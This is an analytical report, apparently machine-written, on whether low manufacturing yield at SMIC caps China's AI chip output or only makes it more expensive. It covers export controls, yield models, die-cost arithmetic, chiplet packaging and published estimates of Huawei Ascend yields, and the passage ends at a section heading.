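# Does low yield cap China's AI compute or only make it more expensive?

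## What low yield is and the two claims about its effect

In chipmaking, yield is the share of dies, the rectangular pieces of silicon cut from a finished wafer, that work well enough to use. Every factory loses some dies to defects. Chinese factories that make AI chips lose a larger share than their Taiwanese rivals, largely because export controls stop Chinese firms from buying the best machines.

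Analysts disagree about what follows from this. Some treat the waste as an expense that a government can pay if it wants the chips badly enough. Others treat it as a limit on how many chips China can make, however much it spends. Anyone estimating China's future AI compute (the computing power available for training and running AI models) has to take a position on this.

### How an AI chip is made

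Chip manufacturing starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon that measures 300 millimetres across in modern factories. Inside a fabrication plant, or fab, a series of machines adds and removes material until the wafer's surface carries dense patterns of transistors and wiring. IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, a think-tank primer, attributes 70 to 80 percent of the $10–20 billion cost of a new fab to these machines. The usual measure of a fab's capacity is its wafer starts per month, the number of wafers it begins processing each month.

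Lithography is the step that draws the patterns. A machine called a scanner projects light onto a coating on the wafer, and other machines then etch the pattern into the material underneath. Shorter wavelengths draw finer lines. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use light of 193 nanometres, and the better "immersion" models hold a layer of water between lens and wafer to sharpen the image. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use light of 13.5 nanometres. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines and accounts for 90 percent of immersion DUV shipments, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026).

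Each generation of manufacturing process is called a process node and is named in nanometres. Smaller numbers mean denser transistors, though the number no longer measures any part of the chip. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, runs two 7 nm-class processes, N+2 and N+3, both without EUV. The research group Epoch AI gives N+3 a density of 113 million transistors per square millimetre. That is about half the density of the process that TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, uses for Nvidia's newest chips.

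When the wafer is finished, test equipment probes each die and a saw cuts the wafer apart. A good die is one that passes its tests and can go on to packaging. Designers build in spare circuits, so a die with a small fault can often still pass and be sold. A larger die is more likely to have a defect, and yield falls exponentially as die area grows. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, built its 2025 flagship, the Ascend 910C, around two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each. The 2026 Ascend 950 uses two smaller dies of about 400 square millimetres each, and Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason for the change.

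Packaging joins the dies into a working device. An AI chip package holds one or more logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and in most leading designs also high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of vertical stacks of memory dies. Both sit on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring that carries data between them. Nvidia's Blackwell, for instance, combines two large logic dies with eight stacks of HBM. Assembly can fail too, so packaging has its own yield, the share of assembled packages that work. A failure at this stage is expensive because it can waste good dies and memory.

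### What the controls deny China

The Dutch government has banned exports of EUV machines to China since 2019. The United States introduced its own controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) revised the equipment rules a year later. Japan and the Netherlands reportedly agreed with Washington in January 2023 to add their own limits, and both have since restricted some DUV scanners and other tools. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* describes a further American ban on Chinese firms using foreign factories, such as TSMC's, to make advanced AI chips. *U.S., China Escalate High-Tech Trade War*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, explains that the American rules have also covered HBM since December 2024, including HBM made in other countries. China therefore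 has to make advanced chips at home with DUV light. A single DUV exposure is too coarse for the finest layers, so Chinese factories use multipatterning, which prints one layer through several exposures or etching steps, each of which can introduce defects.

According to the American Enterprise Institute, a 7 nm logic chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and a DUV factory has to expose each of the dozen or so most critical layers two, three or four times. As a hypothetical example, if this adds 30 steps and each one ruins 1 percent of the dies, only 74 percent of the dies that would otherwise have worked survive. The extra exposures also take up machine time, and the institute estimates that Chinese plants need one and a half to two times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. Multipatterning therefore reduces both the number of wafers each scanner finishes and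 the number of good dies on each wafer.

The controls have gaps. Ball (2025) testified to Congress that the same immersion DUV machines can make both older 28 nm chips and 7 nm ones, and that the Dutch still let certain Chinese firms buy some models to make the older chips. ASML expects China to account for about 20 percent of its sales in 2026, according to Zhang's *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (2026). The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would restrict both sales and servicing of these machines. It had not passed by early December 2026, when five other EU countries backed Dutch opposition to it, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026).

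Even the EUV ban may have been evaded. The US Commerce Department told ASML in June 2026 that it suspected one machine had been diverted. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) discusses the episode. Engineers might learn something from one machine, but it could not supply a national industry.

Imported finished chips add to China's compute regardless of the yield in Chinese factories. Since January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) has reviewed exports of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case instead of presuming denial.

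### The two claims

A supply curve shows how much sellers would deliver at each price. With price on the vertical axis and quantity on the horizontal axis, it normally slopes upward, because producers use their cheapest capacity first and bring in the rest only at higher prices.

If low yield has a **cost effect**, it shifts this curve up. The working dies on a wafer must cover the cost of the defective ones, so any given quantity costs more. The curve still slopes, so a buyer who pays more gets more. Commentators often call this a tax. Harjani, writing for the Lowy Institute in Australia, leans toward this view, arguing that money may not be much of a barrier when the political stakes are high.

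If low yield imposes a **quantity limit**, usually called a cap or ceiling, the supply curve turns vertical at some quantity. Beyond that point, a higher price brings no more chips because factories cannot buy more of some input within the period in question. McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, takes this view and writes that China "simply cannot make enough chips" to close the gap with American firms.

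Neither Harjani nor McGuire argues in terms of supply curves or holds the position in its pure form. Harjani also expects China to meet "hard limits" because it lacks extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and McGuire blames missing machines more than yield itself.

The input whose shortage sets total output is the **binding constraint**: more of any other input adds nothing. Low yield does not make the curve vertical by itself. A shortage of machines, or of memory, does that. What yield determines is how many good dies come out of the wafers that the machines can process, and therefore the quantity at which the curve turns vertical. Two lines of arithmetic show the connection:

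- good dies per month = wafer starts per month × dies per wafer × yield
- cost per good die = cost of a wafer ÷ (dies per wafer × yield)

Yield appears in both, which is why people can cite the same poor yield in support of either claim.

### One yield, two outcomes

A hypothetical factory starts 1,000 wafers a month. Each wafer costs $10,000 to process and holds 60 dies, roughly the number that fit when dies are as large as scanners can print. At a yield of 75 percent, the factory makes 45,000 good dies a month at $222 each, while at 25 percent it makes 15,000 at $667 each.

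Now suppose the factory cannot process more than 1,000 wafers. At the lower yield, it can make only 15,000 dies, even if a buyer wants 45,000. If the buyer doubles the offer to $1,334 a die, the factory still delivers 15,000 and keeps the difference as profit. Only a better yield would increase output, which would double to 30,000 at a yield of 50 percent.

If the factory can instead add wafers at $16,000 each, perhaps by paying other customers to give up their place in the queue, the buyer can have all 45,000 dies. The factory must process 3,000 wafers to produce them, and the buyer pays $42 million instead of $10 million.

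| Case | Wafers per month | Good dies per month | Total cost | Average cost per good die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% yield | 1,000 | 45,000 | $10 million | $222 |
| 25% yield, no extra wafers at any price | 1,000 | 15,000 | $10 million | $667 |
| 25% yield, extra wafers at $16,000 | 3,000 | 45,000 | $42 million | $933 |

The last two rows have the same low yield. The buyer loses two thirds of the chips if the number of wafers is fixed, but gets all of them at about four times the price if more wafers are for sale.

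If each package needs one logic die and the buyer has HBM for only 10,000 packages, memory limits output in all three rows. Tripling the logic yield would then save money but add no packages.

### What decides between them

Whether a real factory resembles the second row or the third depends partly on whether money can increase the supply of the scarce input. Money can do this for much chipmaking equipment. Chinese-made tools rose from 25 to 35 percent of China's market between 2024 and 2025, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*.

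Lithography has been far harder to expand. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares China's output of five lithography machines a year with ASML's 130. The Standard's *Inclusive governance takes center stage* reports plans for about 20 Chinese immersion machines in 2027, which would be a fast rise from a very low base.

Shilov (2026), in *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*, reported that China has 343 immersion machines, 270 of them ASML scanners capable of 7 nm work. The same scanners also make older chips, so the government could move some of them to AI chips and accept the loss of whatever they made before. That lost output adds to the cost of AI chips, so the supply curve still slopes upward up to a point. It becomes vertical when there are no more suitable scanners to move or buy.

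The other condition is the length of time. Over a few weeks, the supply of almost everything in this industry is fixed, whatever buyers offer. Epoch AI allows five months between the start of a memory wafer and the finished AI chip that uses it, so a higher offer today can't increase output before then. Over a year or two, a factory can install scanners that it already owns or can still import. Replacing ASML takes much longer. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) gives a baseline of the mid 2030s for commercial-scale Chinese immersion DUV and the late 2030s for EUV. A claim that yield limits China's output therefore needs a date, because it could be true in 2027 but no longer true in 2037.

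A cost effect can also look like a limit when the price is high enough to exhaust the buyer's budget. If the buyer from the factory that sells extra wafers at $16,000 has $20 million a month, the first $10 million pays for 1,000 wafers and the rest pays for 625 more. Together, these wafers yield 24,375 good dies. Output stays at that level each month, well short of the 45,000 the buyer wanted. Yet another $16,000 would still buy 15 more good dies, and a state can decide to find the money. Harjani notes that China's third national chip fund, announced in 2023, had a target of 300 billion yuan, compared with 200 billion for the previous one. To tell whether low output reflects a limit or a cost effect, an observer has to know whether the factories were turning away buyers who had the money.

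## How low yield raises the cost of a working die

The cost of a working die is wafer cost ÷ (dies per wafer × yield). Larger dies cost more because fewer fit on a wafer and a smaller share of them work. A process that is good enough for phone chips can therefore be very expensive for AI chips, which are larger.

Epoch AI assumes that 70 percent of dies work for the Kirin 9020, a 137 mm² Huawei phone chip, and calculates the yield of a much larger die made with the same process. This report applies the same calculation to the dies in Huawei's Ascend chips, assuming a wafer costs $10,000. Both figures are illustrative, and SMIC's actual yields and costs are uncertain.

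### How many dies fit on a wafer

A 300 mm wafer has an area of π × 150², or 70,686 mm². Dividing that by the area of one die gives too high a count, because some of the rectangles would hang over the round edge. The usual approximation subtracts a term for the rim:

dies per wafer ≈ π × (d ÷ 2)² ÷ A − π × d ÷ √(2 × A)

Here d is the diameter of the wafer and A is the area of the die. The second term is the wafer's circumference divided by the diagonal of a square die. *The Role of Cost in the Integration of Security Features* (2021), a paper on smart-card chips, uses this version and also subtracts any dies the factory sets aside for testing.

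For a 665 mm² die, the size used in the Ascend 910C, the formula gives 106.3 − 25.8 = 80.5, or 80 whole dies per wafer. For a 400 mm² die, the size used in the Ascend 950, it gives 176.7 − 33.3 = 143.4, or 143 whole dies. The real counts are slightly lower because the saw needs a gap between dies.

### From defect density to yield

Defect density is the average number of chip-killing defects per square centimetre of wafer. Leachman (2014), in *Yield Modeling and Analysis*, lecture notes from a Berkeley engineering course, lists typical culprits: particles that short two wires together, pinholes in an insulating layer, scratches. If defects land at random, independently of each other, and a single one is enough to kill a die, the share of dies that escape follows the Poisson model:

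Y = e^(−A × D)

Y is the yield, D is the defect density and A is the die area, now in square centimetres. The product A × D is the average number of defects per die.

The phone chip's yield reveals the density. If 0.70 = e^(−1.37 × D), then D = −ln(0.70) ÷ 1.37 = 0.357 ÷ 1.37, or about 0.26 defects per cm². The yield of a larger die follows from the same density:

- 400 mm²: 4.00 × 0.26 = 1.04 defects per die, and e^(−1.04) = 35 percent
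- 665 mm²: 6.65 × 0.26 = 1.73 defects per die, and e^(−1.73) = 18 percent
- 800 mm²: 8.00 × 0.26 = 2.08 defects per die, and e^(−2.08) = 12 percent

At $10,000 a wafer, the four sizes compare as follows:

| Die area | Dies per wafer | Yield | Good dies per wafer | Cost per good die | Cost per good mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² | 459 | 70% | 321 | $31 | $0.23 |
| 400 mm² | 143 | 35% | 50 | $198 | $0.50 |
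| 665 mm² | 80 | 18% | 14 | $706 | $1.06 |
| 800 mm² | 64 | 12% | 8 | $1,254 | $1.57 |

The 665 mm² die is about two thirds larger than the 400 mm² die, but each working one costs 3.6 times as much, because a wafer holds 1.8 times as many of the smaller dies and their yield is twice as high. If every die worked, the larger one would cost $125, so defective dies account for $581 of its $706 cost.

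Large dies also gain most when a process improves. If SMIC halved its defect density to 0.13 per cm², the phone chip's cost would fall 16 percent, from $31 to $26. The 665 mm² die's cost would fall from $706 to $297.

### Why clustered defects spare large dies

Defects on real wafers tend to cluster, and a second defect on a dead die does no further harm. UMBC's *Economics*, a set of teaching notes on chip testing, illustrates this with a wafer of 22 chips, of which 12 survive when the defects are spread out and 17 survive when they cluster.

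Bogdanov, Bogdanova and Dshkhunyan, in *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture*, trace the problem to 1964, when B. T. Murphy of Bell Labs found the Poisson model badly pessimistic for large chips. Murphy's remedy was to let the defect density vary from place to place and to average the yield over that variation:

Y = ∫ e^(−A × D) f(D) dD

The function f(D) describes how common each density is. Average yield is higher when the density varies across the wafer. Suppose half of the wafer has 0.13 defects per cm² and the other half has 0.39, which keeps the mean at 0.26. For a 665 mm² die, the cleaner half yields 42 percent and the other half 7 percent, so the average is 25 percent, compared with 18 percent when the defects are spread evenly. For the phone chip, the halves yield 84 and 59 percent, and the average of 71 percent is almost the same as with evenly spread defects.

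Murphy tried several shapes for f(D). The version that now carries his name uses a triangle that peaks at the mean density, D₀, and falls to zero at twice the mean:

Y = ((1 − e^(−A × D₀)) ÷ (A × D₀))²

The negative binomial model replaces the triangle with a more flexible curve, the gamma distribution, and adds a cluster parameter, α:

Y = (1 + A × D₀ ÷ α)^(−α)

A low α means strong clustering. According to Leachman, the formula is practically the same as the Poisson model when α is 10 or more, and close to Murphy's when α is 5. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Yield Modeling* (2008) gives an α of 1.5 to 2 as typical for memory chips and microprocessors. The American industry's 1997 technology roadmap also adopted this model, according to Semiconductor Digest.

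For a fair comparison, each model must give the same 70 percent yield for the phone chip. With α = 2, this requires (1 + 1.37 × D₀ ÷ 2)^(−2) = 0.70, which gives a defect density of 0.285. The yield of a 665 mm² die is then (1 + 6.65 × 0.285 ÷ 2)^(−2), or 26 percent.

| Model | Defects per cm² | Yield at 400 mm² | Yield at 665 mm² | Yield at 800 mm² | Cost per good 665 mm² die |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
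| Poisson | 0.26 | 35% | 18% | 12% | $706 |
| Murphy | 0.27 | 38% | 22% | 17% | $575 |
| Negative binomial, α = 2 | 0.29 | 41% | 26% | 22% | $474 |

Leachman considers the Poisson model accurate for dies up to about 25 mm², or where the average die has less than one defect. Both Ascend dies are larger than that and average more than one defect, though the 400 mm² die is only just over one. The Poisson figure of 18 percent is therefore probably too low for a process that yields 70 percent on the phone chip.

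Some losses don't depend on die size, such as those from a machine that drifts out of adjustment and spoils part of a wafer. In 2002 and 2003, Leachman and Neil Berglund surveyed factories at five chip companies and found that these systematic losses were about as large as the losses from random defects. If that holds for the phone chip, its 70 percent yield is the product of a systematic yield of 85 percent and a random yield of 82 percent. Only the random yield falls as die area increases. The implied density would drop to 0.14 defects per cm², and the 665 mm² die would yield 0.85 × e^(−6.65 × 0.14), or about 33 percent, so each working die would cost $377.

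So the large die could cost $377 or $706 at the same phone-chip yield. Anyone who estimates AI chip yields from phone chips has to decide how much of the yield loss depends on die area.

### What multipatterning adds

The Poisson model is still useful for comparing processes because defect densities from separate manufacturing steps add. Each extra step multiplies the yield by a factor below one, which is lower for larger dies. A step that adds 0.0015 defects per cm² ruins 1 percent of 665 mm² dies but only 0.2 percent of phone chips. At these rates, 74 percent of the large dies would survive the 30 extra steps in the earlier example, compared with 94 percent of the phone chips.

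In the simplest form of multipatterning, the factory prints and etches every other line of a layer, then prints the rest in the gaps. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, points out that this doubles the lithography cost and much of the cost of the other tools. One pass can involve dozens of steps, because the factory has to deposit masking layers, apply and bake the light-sensitive coating, expose and develop it, etch the pattern, clean the wafer and measure the result. SemiAnalysis reported a sequence of more than 40 steps, including three EUV exposures, on one Intel metal layer.

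Three passes are harder than two because small variations between them have to stay within tighter limits. Michael Lercel of ASML says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Single Vs. Multi-Patterning EUV* that, at the finest spacing, double patterning with immersion DUV can print only plain parallel lines, and any other shape needs more exposures.

Another technique, self-aligned quadruple patterning, needs fewer exposures but more deposition and etching. The factory prints a set of lines, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines, which leaves two narrow walls where each line stood. It then repeats the process on the walls. Semiconductor Digest counts one immersion exposure, two film depositions, two wet etches and four plasma etches in one such sequence. This produces a grating of unbroken lines, so the factory needs more masks to cut them into circuits.

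ASML, which had an interest in selling EUV machines, counted 34 lithography steps for a 7 nm process with immersion multipatterning and 9 with EUV alone, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm lithography choices*. These figures presumably cover only the finest layers, since the full process has more than 80.

Most of the added wafer cost is machine time, because the factory has to recover the price of its scanners, etchers and deposition tools from the wafers they process. Electricity and water add only a few dollars per wafer for each pass, based on SemiAnalysis's figures of about 25 kilowatt-hours and 15 litres.

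However, a factory buys masks, the plates that carry the pattern for each exposure, only once for each chip design, so their cost per wafer depends on volume. *Mozart* (2025), a paper on chip design, divides this one-time cost by the number of units. If multipatterning adds $10 million of masks, that adds $1,000 per wafer in a run of 10,000 wafers, but only $100 in a run of 100,000. This part of the extra cost shrinks as China makes more chips of each design.

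The extra steps also take time. A wafer takes an average of four months to make, according to SEMI, the equipment industry's trade association, so a factory that makes 100,000 wafers a month has 400,000 in progress. If multipatterning adds a month, the factory has to finance another 100,000 unfinished wafers. If half of each wafer's $10,000 cost has already been spent and interest is 10 percent a year, that adds only about $42 per wafer. The delay probably does more harm by making engineers wait a month longer to learn whether a change has improved the yield.

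The machines themselves may account for little of the cost difference between DUV and EUV wafers. Korczynski (2018), in *Cost modeling 22nm pitch patterning approaches*, set all yield losses to zero and found similar costs for immersion and EUV processes. EUV came out ahead because it lost fewer dies and took less time. The EUV processes in that comparison also used multipatterning, so the gap could be wider at 7 nm, where one EUV exposure is often enough. But fewer exposures don't always lower costs. According to Bits&Chips, the newest EUV machines save money only when one of their exposures replaces at least three on an older EUV machine.

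Suppose the 30 extra steps raise the cost of a wafer from $8,000 to $10,000. They would also lower the yield of a 665 mm² die from 24 percent to 18, so a wafer would give 14 good dies at $706 each instead of 19 at $419. The more expensive wafer raises the cost of a good die by 25 percent and the lower yield raises it by a further 35 percent, which multiply to an increase of 69 percent. If Korczynski's result carries over to SMIC, the 25 percent is too high and nearly all of the increase comes from lost dies.

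### Smaller dies in one package

A chip designer cannot change the defect density but can make the dies smaller, as Huawei did when it moved from the 910C to the 950. At 0.26 defects per cm², the two logic dies in a 910C would cost $1,412, and the two in a 950 would cost $396. Part of that difference arises because the 950 has 40 percent less logic silicon, but the cost per square millimetre of working die also falls by about half, from $1.06 to $0.50. Epoch AI notes that many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, so Huawei never paid the higher cost on those. It would have paid a similar cost if it had moved the same large dies to SMIC.

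Splitting an 800 mm² die into two 400 mm² dies produces more working processors per wafer only if the factory tests the halves before joining them. Each half has a 35 percent chance of working, so the chance that both halves of an untested pair work is 35 percent × 35 percent, or about 12 percent, the same as for a single 800 mm² die. With testing, the factory can throw away the bad halves and join the good ones, so one wafer gives 25 working pairs instead of 8 working 800 mm² dies.

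The tests therefore have to keep bad dies out of packages, which is harder at low yield because there are more bad dies to catch. The cost model in *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) accounts for bad dies that pass the tests. Suppose a test misses 5 percent of bad dies. Then 1 percent of two-die packages contain a bad die when yield is 90 percent, compared with 16 percent when yield is 35 percent.

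Losses in packaging then raise the cost further:

cost per working package = (logic dies + memory + assembly) ÷ packaging yield

Each part the factory attaches to a package adds a chance of failure. If each attachment succeeds 98 percent of the time, 82 percent (0.98¹⁰) of packages with two logic dies and eight memory stacks will work. That is close to the 80 percent Epoch AI assumes for Huawei's 910-series chips. If the memory and assembly for a 950-type package cost an illustrative $1,500, failures at an 80 percent success rate add $474 to the cost of each working package, only $99 of which is for the logic dies.

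Each further split of the logic saves less silicon, while the risk of a failed assembly keeps growing. The figures below are for 800 mm² of logic divided into equal dies, with four memory stacks, the same $1,500 for memory and assembly, and a 98 percent chance that each attachment succeeds.

| Logic dies | Yield per die | Cost of good logic dies | Packaging yield | Cost per working package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
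| 1 × 800 mm² | 12% | $1,254 | 90% | $3,050 |
| 2 × 400 mm² | 35% | $396 | 89% | $2,140 |
| 4 × 200 mm² | 59% | $220 | 85% | $2,020 |
| 8 × 100 mm² | 77% | $162 | 78% | $2,120 |

Splitting one die into two saves about $900. Going from two to four saves another $120, and at eight dies the cost rises again. That second saving might vanish in practice, because every split requires extra circuits to carry data between the dies, and those take up area. Data also moves more slowly between dies than within one, and moving it uses more power.

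*CATCH* (2025), a cost model for multi-die chips, found that the best die size changes with the defect density of the process. For TSMC's 7 nm process at 0.1 defects per cm², *Chiplet Cloud* (Peng, Davidson and colleagues, 2023) puts the price of a 750 mm² chip at twice that of a 150 mm² one, evidently per unit of area. At 0.26 defects per cm², the Poisson model raises that ratio to nearly six. A company with a high-defect process therefore has more to gain from small dies than TSMC's customers do. TechInsights, in *The $100 Billion Question* (2026), expects smaller dies and advanced packaging to give Chinese AI chip firms reasonable yields and large volumes.

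Huawei may not be able to keep its dies small, though. It plans to offer four times the performance by the Ascend 970 in 2028, but Epoch AI expects the next SMIC process to add only 20 percent in transistor density. Most of the improvement would have to come from larger dies or more dies per package, which would bring back some of the losses that the 950 avoided.

### Rescuing flawed dies

AI chips consist largely of identical processing cores, so the manufacturer can switch off a defective core and sell the rest of the die. Makers of graphics chips have long done this. *Analytical Cost Metrics* (2018) notes that the many configurations in a product family come from sorting dies of only a few designs.

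The Poisson model also gives the share of dies with exactly one defect, which is A × D × e^(−A × D). For the 665 mm² die, this is 1.73 × 18 percent, or 31 percent, so more dies have one defect than none. Suppose the cores cover 60 percent of the die and the manufacturer can tolerate one bad core. It can then use 60 percent of the single-defect dies, which doubles the yield from 18 to 36 percent. The cost per usable die falls from $706 to $346. For the 400 mm² die, the yield rises from 35 to 57 percent and the cost falls from $198 to $122.

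On a 33-core die sold as a 32-core chip, the spare core takes up about 2 percent of the area, which costs little compared with the savings. The company could use dies with more bad cores, but it would have to add more spares or sell a slower chip. It would still lose dies with a defect in the other 40 percent of the area, such as the circuits that connect to memory, unless those had spares too.

Salvage also makes yield figures hard to compare. For the same wafers, one company could truthfully report a yield of 18 percent and another 36 percent, depending on how many working cores each requires per die.

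## Estimates of Chinese yields and wafer costs

SMIC does not publish its yields. Almost every estimate comes from a handful of news reports and research notes that rely on anonymous sources, and many articles that seem to confirm an estimate only repeat it. Published estimates for the large dies in Huawei's Ascend chips range from 20 to 50 percent.

### The published figures, 2023 to 2026

The first detailed estimate appeared in September 2023, soon after Huawei released a phone with a SMIC-made processor, the Kirin 9000S. In the SemiAnalysis article *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) put the defect density of the N+2 process at about 0.14 per cm², roughly twice TSMC's level on similar processes. They got the number from contacts in China and admitted that it was hearsay. They also noted that the chip's structures looked clean in microscope images and that different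 phones with the chip performed similarly. They rejected a rival claim of 10 percent yield as nonsense.

The Financial Times reported much worse figures in February 2024. Sources close to Chinese chip firms told the newspaper that SMIC's yield was less than a third of TSMC's and that its 5 nm and 7 nm products cost 40 to 50 percent more, according to a summary by Chen, a moderator on the engineering forum SemiWiki. Chip engineers gave Asia Times their own guesses at the time, putting SMIC's yield at 50 percent for 7 nm and 30 to 40 percent for 5 nm. Neither the summary nor the guesses specify a product or die size for these yields.

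Later that year, a Korean press report said that four in five dies for the Ascend 910B, an AI chip, were defective. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* doubted that the total yield was so low, because the translation did not make clear whether these dies were unusable or merely had defects. In November 2024, Reuters reported a yield of about 20 percent for the 910C, made on N+2. TrendForce, a market research firm, compared this with the 70 percent that commercial production generally needs. Trivium China's *Huawei plans to push Ascend 910C into mass production in 2025* (2024) noted that the older 910B reportedly had a yield of 50 percent.

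Three months later, the Financial Times reported that the yield of Huawei's latest AI chips had risen to nearly 40 percent, from 20 percent a year earlier. The report, quoted by Wccftech, cited two people with knowledge of the matter. The improvement made the Ascend line profitable for the first time, according to Tsai and Li's *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*. Huawei's next target was 60 percent, which TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025) describes as the industry standard for such chips.

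CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, published in March 2025, rejected the new figure. The think tank's industry sources maintained that the yield was still 20 percent. According to CSIS, a wafer holds about 80 of the 665.61 mm² dies used in the 910B, of which about 16 are fully functional. An unknown number of the others work at reduced performance. For the smaller processors in Huawei's phones, CSIS gives a yield of 50 to 70 percent.

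Morgan Stanley expected SMIC's yield on AI chips to be 30 percent by the end of 2025. Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* reported the figure from a fragment of a research note on social media. Late in 2025, Bloomberg gave a yield of about 20 percent for the largest dies of Cambricon, another Chinese AI chip designer. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* identifies the products as the Siyuan 590 and 690, both made on SMIC's N+2 process.

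The newest assessments of N+3 are judgments more than measurements. In March, TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concluded that the process makes production-quality phone chips but would have low yields on the much larger dies of data-centre chips. In May, TechInsights was more hopeful about designs with smaller dies. Epoch AI's 70 percent yield for a phone chip, which the previous section used as the starting point for its calculations, is also an assumption.

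Figures for SMIC's "5 nm" process need particular care. A Korean article reposted on SemiWiki gave an expected yield of about 30 percent and an expected price 50 percent above TSMC's. Kiwoom Securities, a Korean broker, put the yield at a third of TSMC's, according to Wccftech. Both resemble figures the Financial Times reported in 2024, so they may not be independent. The "5 nm" label is also doubtful. Patel and colleagues used it in 2023 for the future N+3 process, but the N+3 that SMIC later shipped is about as dense as TSMC's 6 nm process.

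### Why the figures differ

Some of the disagreement comes only from differences in die size. A process with 0.24 defects per cm² would yield 72 percent on a 137 mm² phone chip and 20 percent on a 910B die, so either figure could be correctly reported as "SMIC's 7 nm yield."

A second cause is the definition of a working die. CSIS suspects that the Financial Times' sources counted dies with degraded performance as well as perfect ones. The arithmetic makes this plausible. If 20 percent of 910B dies have no defect, the Poisson model implies that another 32 percent have exactly one. To report a yield of 40 percent, Huawei would need to use a little over 60 percent of those, about the same share as in the earlier example with one spare core. However, CSIS also heard that Huawei's customers have little interest in degraded chips, and a change in counting would not explain why the line became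 profitable.

Dies can also fail without a defect, for example because a transistor switches too slowly or draws too much power. The share of dies that meet such speed and power limits is called the parametric yield. Patel and colleagues regarded it as the more important unknown in 2023. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) reported rumours that SMIC's parametric yields were poor, especially on large dies. SMIC could therefore have a fairly low defect density and still lose most of its Ascend dies.

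Yield estimates can also differ because some leave out losses before or after the die test. Factories sometimes scrap a wafer partway through production, and a yield based on finished wafers excludes its dies. If SMIC scrapped one wafer in ten, a 20 percent yield on finished wafers would be an 18 percent yield on all the wafers it started. More chips are lost in packaging, which comes after the die test. Industry sources told CSIS that about 75 percent of 910Cs survive packaging. At that rate, one source might report a 40 percent yield by counting good dies, while another reports 30 percent for the same chips by also subtracting packaging losses.

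People who supply yield figures often have an interest in them. A supplier that wants orders or investment benefits from a high figure, while one that fears tighter export controls may prefer a low one. Patel and colleagues presented their favourable estimate in an article that argued the controls had failed and proposed stricter ones. CSIS wanted better enforcement, and its low figure supported the view that controls on equipment were working. Neither source was neutral or had access to SMIC's test data, though that doesn't make either estimate wrong.

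### Can one defect density explain them?

Under the Poisson model, CSIS's 20% yield figure implies a defect density of −ln(0.20) ÷ 6.656, or 0.24 defects per cm². The table shows the densities implied by the other estimates, calculated the same way, and the yield each density would give for a phone chip and for a 910B die.

| Estimate | Implied defects per cm² | Yield at 137 mm² | Yield at 665 mm² |
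|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, 2023: density of 0.14 | 0.14 | 83% | 39% |
| Reuters, 2024: 50% on the 910B | 0.10 | 87% | 50% |
| Financial Times, 2025: 40% on the 910C's dies | 0.14 | 83% | 40% |
| CSIS, 2025: 20% on the 910B | 0.24 | 72% | 20% |
| CSIS, 2025: 50–70% on phone chips | 0.51–0.26 | 50–70% | 3–18% |
| Morgan Stanley, forecast for end of 2025: 30% | 0.18 | 78% | 30% |

The 2023 defect density implies almost exactly the 40 percent yield of early 2025. The two figures could both be right about random defects, but then SMIC's defect density did not improve in between, although the Financial Times reported that the yield had doubled. Both sources can be right about the trend only if the earlier losses came largely from something other than random defects.

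If random defects caused all the losses, CSIS's yield figures for phone chips and the 910B would be consistent only at the top of its phone-chip range. A 50 percent yield for phone chips would imply a yield of about 3 percent for the 910B die, not 20. Systematic losses, such as those from drifting machines and missed speed targets, could explain the difference. If they removed 37 percent of all dies and random defects had a density of 0.17 per cm², the phone chip would yield 50 percent and the 910B die 20 percent. Losing 37 percent this way would be a lot, but CSIS also heard that SMIC lacked the inspection and measurement tools engineers need to find such problems.

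Reuters' two figures, 50 percent for the 910B and 20 percent for the 910C, are harder to reconcile because the 910C consists of two 910B dies in one package. The same die cannot have two different yields unless the standard changes. If Huawei joined dies without testing them first, both would work 25 percent of the time, and packaging losses would reduce that to 19 percent, close to the reported 20 percent. But that would be a very wasteful way to build an expensive chip. Huawei may instead hold the 910C to a stricter performance standard, or one of the sources may be mistaken.

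Bloomberg's figure of 20 percent for Cambricon is some evidence that the 40 percent is too high. At a defect density of 0.14, even an 850 mm² die, about the largest a scanner can print, would yield roughly 30 percent. Either N+2 had more defects than the Financial Times' figure implies, or Cambricon's chips also failed for other reasons. Huawei is SMIC's most important customer and has had longer to adapt its designs to the process, so some difference between the two companies' yields would not be surprising.

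Most of the N+2 evidence on large dies fits a defect density of 0.14 to 0.24 per square centimeter, which gives a yield of 20 to 40 percent for a die the size of the 910B. The 50 percent figure and any yield derived from the worst phone-chip estimates fall outside this range.

### The Ascend dies that came from TSMC

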